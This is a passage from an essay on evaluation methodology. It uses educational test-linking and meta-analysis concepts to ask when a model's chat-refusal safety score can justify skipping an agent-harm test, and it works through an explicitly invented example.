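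A larger study found almost the same rate. Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021) tested 201 networks with at least four treatments each and detected inconsistency in 14% (*Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*). The test misses some inconsistent networks and wrongly flags 5% of consistent ones. If it detects half of the inconsistent networks, the true share of inconsistent networks is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 20%. If it detects 80%, the true share is 12%.

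When there is no direct evidence, *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison*, a review of these techniques, recommends closely examining how similar the trials are. This is sensible but doesn't fully replace direct evidence. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013), in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, found that similarity ratings didn't predict well enough where direct and indirect results would disagree. Expert opinion that two AI evaluations look alike may be no better at predicting this.

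The problem is also easier in medicine, where both sets of trials measure the same outcome, such as strokes, and randomisation protects each link from confounding. A transfer from chat refusal to agent behaviour relies on correlations between two different outcomes, without randomisation. The failure rate for AI evaluations is therefore more likely to be above one in seven than below it.

### What school testers require of a link

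Paul Holland and Neil Dorans classified the ways of linking two tests, and *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes their categories. Three of these categories correspond to different kinds of credit.

**Equating** makes scores interchangeable. It applies to alternate forms of one test, built to the same specification and equally reliable, such as the versions of the SAT that students take on different dates.

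**Concordance** aligns the scales of two similar but distinct tests, such as the SAT and the ACT. If 70% of students score below one mark on the SAT and 70% score below another on the ACT, a concordance table pairs those marks. The paired scores are comparable for the group as a whole but not interchangeable.

**Prediction** estimates a score on one test from a score on another, using the scores of people who took both. It sets the weakest requirements for the tests, which needn't measure the same thing.

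Treating a concordance as a prediction leads to overconfidence. A concordance matches a score one standard deviation above the mean on X with a score one standard deviation above the mean on Y. If the correlation is 0.7, models with that score on X will average only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean on Y. Moses notes that one can align even two sets of random numbers, although the result would predict nothing.

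Dorans therefore argued that nobody should publish a concordance unless the two tests correlate at 0.866 or more. The number comes from the share of the uncertainty about Y that a prediction from X removes:

$$1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

A correlation of 0.866 between two tests halves the uncertainty in predicting one score from the other. The reduction is 41% at 0.81, the product of the two correlations originally assumed for model F. It is 31% at 0.72, the correlation that Wang and colleagues measured between jailbreak resistance and AgentHarm with capability held fixed. Neither would meet the 50% standard for a table that converts scores between college entrance exams.

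When no one has taken both test A and test B, testers connect them through an anchor, test C. One group takes A and C, and another takes B and C. The running case uses this design. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) explains that testers can't correlate A with B directly in this design, and that the anchor must have the same content as the tests it connects. A capability index doesn't meet that requirement for two tests of harmful compliance.

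*Technical Aspects of Links* is a chapter of *Uncommon Measures*, a National Research Council report. President Clinton had proposed voluntary national tests in 1997, and opponents suggested using statistics to make existing tests comparable instead. Congress asked the Council whether a single scale could cover commercial tests, state tests and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what students know. The Council concluded that this wasn't feasible, and that linking fewer tests wouldn't help much unless they were very similar in content, format, margin of error, use and consequences.

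An earlier link between North Carolina's state mathematics test and NAEP predicted statewide results well, but it needed adjusting by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Testers could use it for the state's average but not for an individual student. When researchers in Iowa compared how two tests sorted the same students into achievement levels, the results differed for two-thirds or more of the students at the advanced level. Deciding whether to release one AI model is like judging an individual student rather than estimating a state's average.

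Links also went out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the state tests rose somewhat more than scores on NAEP, apparently because teachers had adapted their lessons to the state tests, which had consequences for schools. As a result, the older link predicted NAEP scores that were too high. Developers who train models on material resembling X can make a link inaccurate in the same way.

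### Writing down the claim first

The first step in checking a transfer is to state exactly what the credit means. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which is directly measurable, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. "F would pass the agent test" is a claim about a criterion, so other models' results on the test can support or refute it. "F is safe as an agent" is a claim about a construct, and even running the agent test on F wouldn't settle it.

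The claim might be that model F, when used through the programming interface with its released safeguards, would take no forbidden action in at least 75% of the agent test's tasks. Whoever makes the claim should also state which models the link covers, how long it will remain in use and how often a credit may turn out wrong. The National Research Council gives a similar target as an example, which is that a link should classify at least 95% of students correctly.

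This statement should also name the source evaluation, because a developer that can choose it later may deliberately choose a poor one. Testers commonly say that a weak student offered two forms of a test should take the less reliable one, where luck matters more. Similarly, if the pass mark is 95%, a model with a true refusal rate of 93% has about a 4% chance of passing a test with 500 prompts and a 31% chance of passing one with 50.

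California once considered letting school districts choose among several linked tests, with financial rewards for high scores. Many people feared that districts would pick whichever test best matched their curriculum, and the state eventually used a single test for everyone.

### Collecting an overlap sample

An overlap sample is a set of models that have taken both X and Y. It lets testers compare X and Y directly instead of through the reference benchmark. The models should resemble those that will later receive credit, and some must have failed X. If testers run Y only on models that passed X, they can't tell how much passing X changes the likelihood of passing Y.

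All the models should take each test under the same conditions. Desai and colleagues checked their model rankings on 14 benchmarks against those from HELM, an older collection of results. On ten of them the average correlation was 0.74. On the other four it was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts contained worked examples that showed models how to format an answer. Only three models appeared in both collections, so the figures are very rough. Even so, in a sample assembled from published scores, some of the differences between models could come from how they were tested.

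The number of models needed depends on how precise the correlation must be. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin, and converts back:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The table applies this to an observed correlation of 0.8. The last column converts the interval into a range for the share of models passing X that also pass Y, assuming scores are normally distributed and both pass marks are at the median.

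| Models in the sample | 95% interval for the correlation | Pass rate on Y after passing X |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.45 to 0.94 | 65% to 89% |
| 31 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 71% to 86% |
| 53 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 74% to 84% |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.84 | 77% to 82% |

An observed correlation of 0.8 across 13 models could reflect a fairly weak relation or a very strong one. Across 53 models, the same correlation is clearly useful, but most of the interval is still below Dorans's standard.

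These figures treat every model as an independent case, which overstates the evidence when several come from one family. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families, so they repeatedly drew whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculated the correlation each time. The spread of the results gives an interval that accounts for similarity between models in the same family. Its width should usually fall between the widths in the rows for 31 and 53 models.

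Counting passes avoids any assumption about the shape of the scores, but it requires more models. Suppose every model in the sample that passed X also passed Y. To be 95% confident that the true pass rate on Y among models that pass X is above 80%, there must be at least 14 such models. Showing a rate above 90% requires 29, and a rate above 95% requires 59. A single failure on Y raises all three numbers.

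### What the sample could show about model F

Suppose testers collect 40 models, each with a chat test result, an agent test result and an index value. These figures are invented, but they resemble real safety results more closely than the strong links assumed at the start.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat test (X) | 90% | 6 | 96% |
| Capability index (Z) | 140 | 8 | 144 |
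| Agent test (Y) | 72% | 12 | Not taken |

In this sample, the chat test correlates with the index at 0.30, the agent test correlates with the index at 0.40, and the two tests correlate with each other at 0.70. The two correlations with the index are by themselves consistent with any correlation between the tests from −0.75 to 0.99, and the product of those two correlations is only 0.12.

The next question is whether the index screens off the chat test from the agent test. With all three correlations available, we can calculate the correlation with Z held fixed:

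$$r_{XY \cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.12}{\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.84}} \approx 0.66$$

Its 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.81, so the index doesn't screen off the chat test, and F's pass is real evidence.

A fitted equation that uses both results turns this evidence into a predicted score:

$$\hat y = 72 + 1.27\,(x - 90) + 0.31\,(z - 140)$$

For F, the prediction is about 81, with a standard error of 8.7 points. If the errors are roughly normal, we can work out F's chance of reaching the pass mark of 75, and how much each piece of information contributes:

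| What the testers know about F | Predicted agent score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 40% |
| Index value only | 74 | 48% |
| Chat score only | 80 | 73% |
| Both | 81 | 75% |

The original argument used the index to connect the two tests, but here nearly all the evidence comes from the chat result, so a tester could ignore the index and lose almost nothing.

The 95% range for F's agent score is still wide, from 63 to 99. A larger sample wouldn't narrow it much. Even with 400 models, the standard error would be about 8.2 points instead of 8.7, because individual models differ that much from the fitted line. A source test more like the agent test would help far more. If the two correlated at 0.95, the standard error would be about 4 points.

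### Checking subgroups and later models

A large sample can give a precise link that is wrong for the model in question. *Coming to Terms* (National Academies Press, from the interim report that preceded *Uncommon Measures*) notes that a link becomes more accurate with more test takers, but its consistency across groups depends on the tests and on what the test takers have learned.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, turned this into a measurement. For each score x, compare the Y score that the link gives when fitted to everyone, e(x), with the one it gives when fitted only to group g:

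$$\mathrm{RMSD}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma_Y}\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,\big[e_g(x) - e(x)\big]^2}$$

Here w is each group's share of the sample and σ is the standard deviation of Y. A value of zero means the groups share one link at that score.

Suppose that F's developer made eight of the 40 models. An equation fitted to those eight predicts 73 for a model with F's results, and one fitted to the other 32 predicts 83. The measure is then 0.33, or four points of agent score. But the figure that matters for F is the eight-point gap between the 73 predicted from its own developer's models and the overall prediction of 81. Moses reports a similar criticism from Kolen and Brennan, that an overall average can hide how far apart two particular groups are.

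With a prediction of 73, F's chance of passing falls from 75% to about 41%. Eight models is a small sample, and anyone who compares enough developers will find one that looks unusual by chance. But here the difference between the groups is about three standard errors, so it would be unwise to judge F by the equation for all developers.

An analyst should make the same comparison across types of model, such as general and specialised ones, and across scoring methods. To compare two scoring methods, the analyst can use both to grade the same responses, as in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study. The analyst should also check that the sample contains models similar to F, as BenchPress does in its trust estimates.

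Testers can also check the transfer on models released after the sample. They fix the equation and the rule for granting credit, predict the new models' results on Y, and then run Y. Virginia did something similar when it changed its school tests in the 1990s. It linked the old test to the new one, predicted the next year's results and compared them with the actual ones. The predictions were good for the state as a whole, but their accuracy varied a good deal between districts.

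The predicted probabilities should also match actual pass rates. Suppose the rule gives each of 20 new models a 90% chance of passing Y, and five of them fail. If the probabilities were right, five or more failures would happen only about 4% of the time, so the testers should stop granting credit and find out what changed.

Desai and colleagues did a weaker version of this check by analysing models from before and after October 2024 separately. Their main findings held in both groups, which is reassuring about the general patterns. But analysing the groups separately doesn't test whether an equation fitted to the earlier models would have predicted the later models' scores.

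### How high should the required probability be?

The answer depends on what a wrong credit would cost. Let C be the cost of running Y, including the delay, and L the cost of crediting a model that would have failed. If running Y would reliably prevent that loss, skipping it makes sense only when the expected loss is smaller than the cost of the test:

$$(1-p)\,L < C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

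The required probability is 90% if a wrong credit is ten times as bad as having to run the test, and 99% if it is a hundred times as bad.

F has a 75% chance of passing before allowing for its developer, so giving it credit instead of running the agent test would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost less than four times as much as the test. If the test costs $5,000, that limit is $20,000. Releasing an agent that makes forbidden wire transfers could easily cost more, so the developer should run the test.

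Even if F had refused every harmful request in the chat test, its predicted agent score would have been 86 and its chance of passing about 89%. No model with F's index value could reach a 90% chance of passing based on this chat test, which is useful to know before anyone puts more effort into F's chat score.

The same evidence is good enough for a decision where a mistake would do less harm. If a laboratory has twenty models and can run the agent test on only five of them at first, it could reasonably use the predicted scores to choose those five. A wrong choice would waste some time, but the laboratory could still test the other models later.

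The probability is an estimate, so a value just above the requirement isn't enough. If a reasonable change to the sample, such as leaving out one developer, moves the probability below the requirement, the evidence is too weak to replace the test.

### Does the overlap sample defeat the purpose?

This procedure runs Y 40 times, although the purpose of a transfer is to avoid running Y. The testers only need to collect the sample once and can use it for many later models, so whether the procedure is worthwhile depends on how many of those models there are.

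At $5,000 a test, the sample costs $200,000. Suppose the rule gives testers enough confidence to credit a third of later models, and they still run Y on one in five of those as a check. This saves an average of about $1,330 per later model, so the testers recover the cost of the sample after 150 models. A developer that releases ten models a year would never recover it, because the link would be out of date long before the developer had released that many. A company that hosts thousands of customised models might recover it in a few weeks.

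The check takes much less work if many developers have already run Y for their own reasons, because their results then only have to be collected and checked. Simple tests also take less work. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips to cover 53 models and 56 benchmarks, or about 20 minutes for each combination. They left out tasks with more than one turn to limit the computing needed, so an agent test would take longer. They have published their data and suggest that someone with a new benchmark could run it on a subset of the same models and compare the results with theirs.

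Links between tests can go out of date quickly, as happened in education. In the early 1970s, the US government paid for the Anchor Test Study, which linked eight reading tests taken by nearly 90% of the students tested in the states. The contract was worth $1 million, and about 200,000 students took part in one phase alone. The links were good, but the tests had changed so much by the time the study came out that it was already obsolete.

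AI models and tests change faster than school tests did. Replacing part of the sample with recent models every few months would spread the cost and keep the link closer to current models. Spot checks on credited models matter for the same reason. Testers should choose those models at random, because checking only the ones that look suspicious won't show how often the rule is wrong about the others.

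Owners of private tests could also run them on an overlap sample and publish how well other evaluations predict the results. An outsider could then estimate a new model's chance of passing without seeing the questions. The published results would be much better evidence than two correlations with a capability index.
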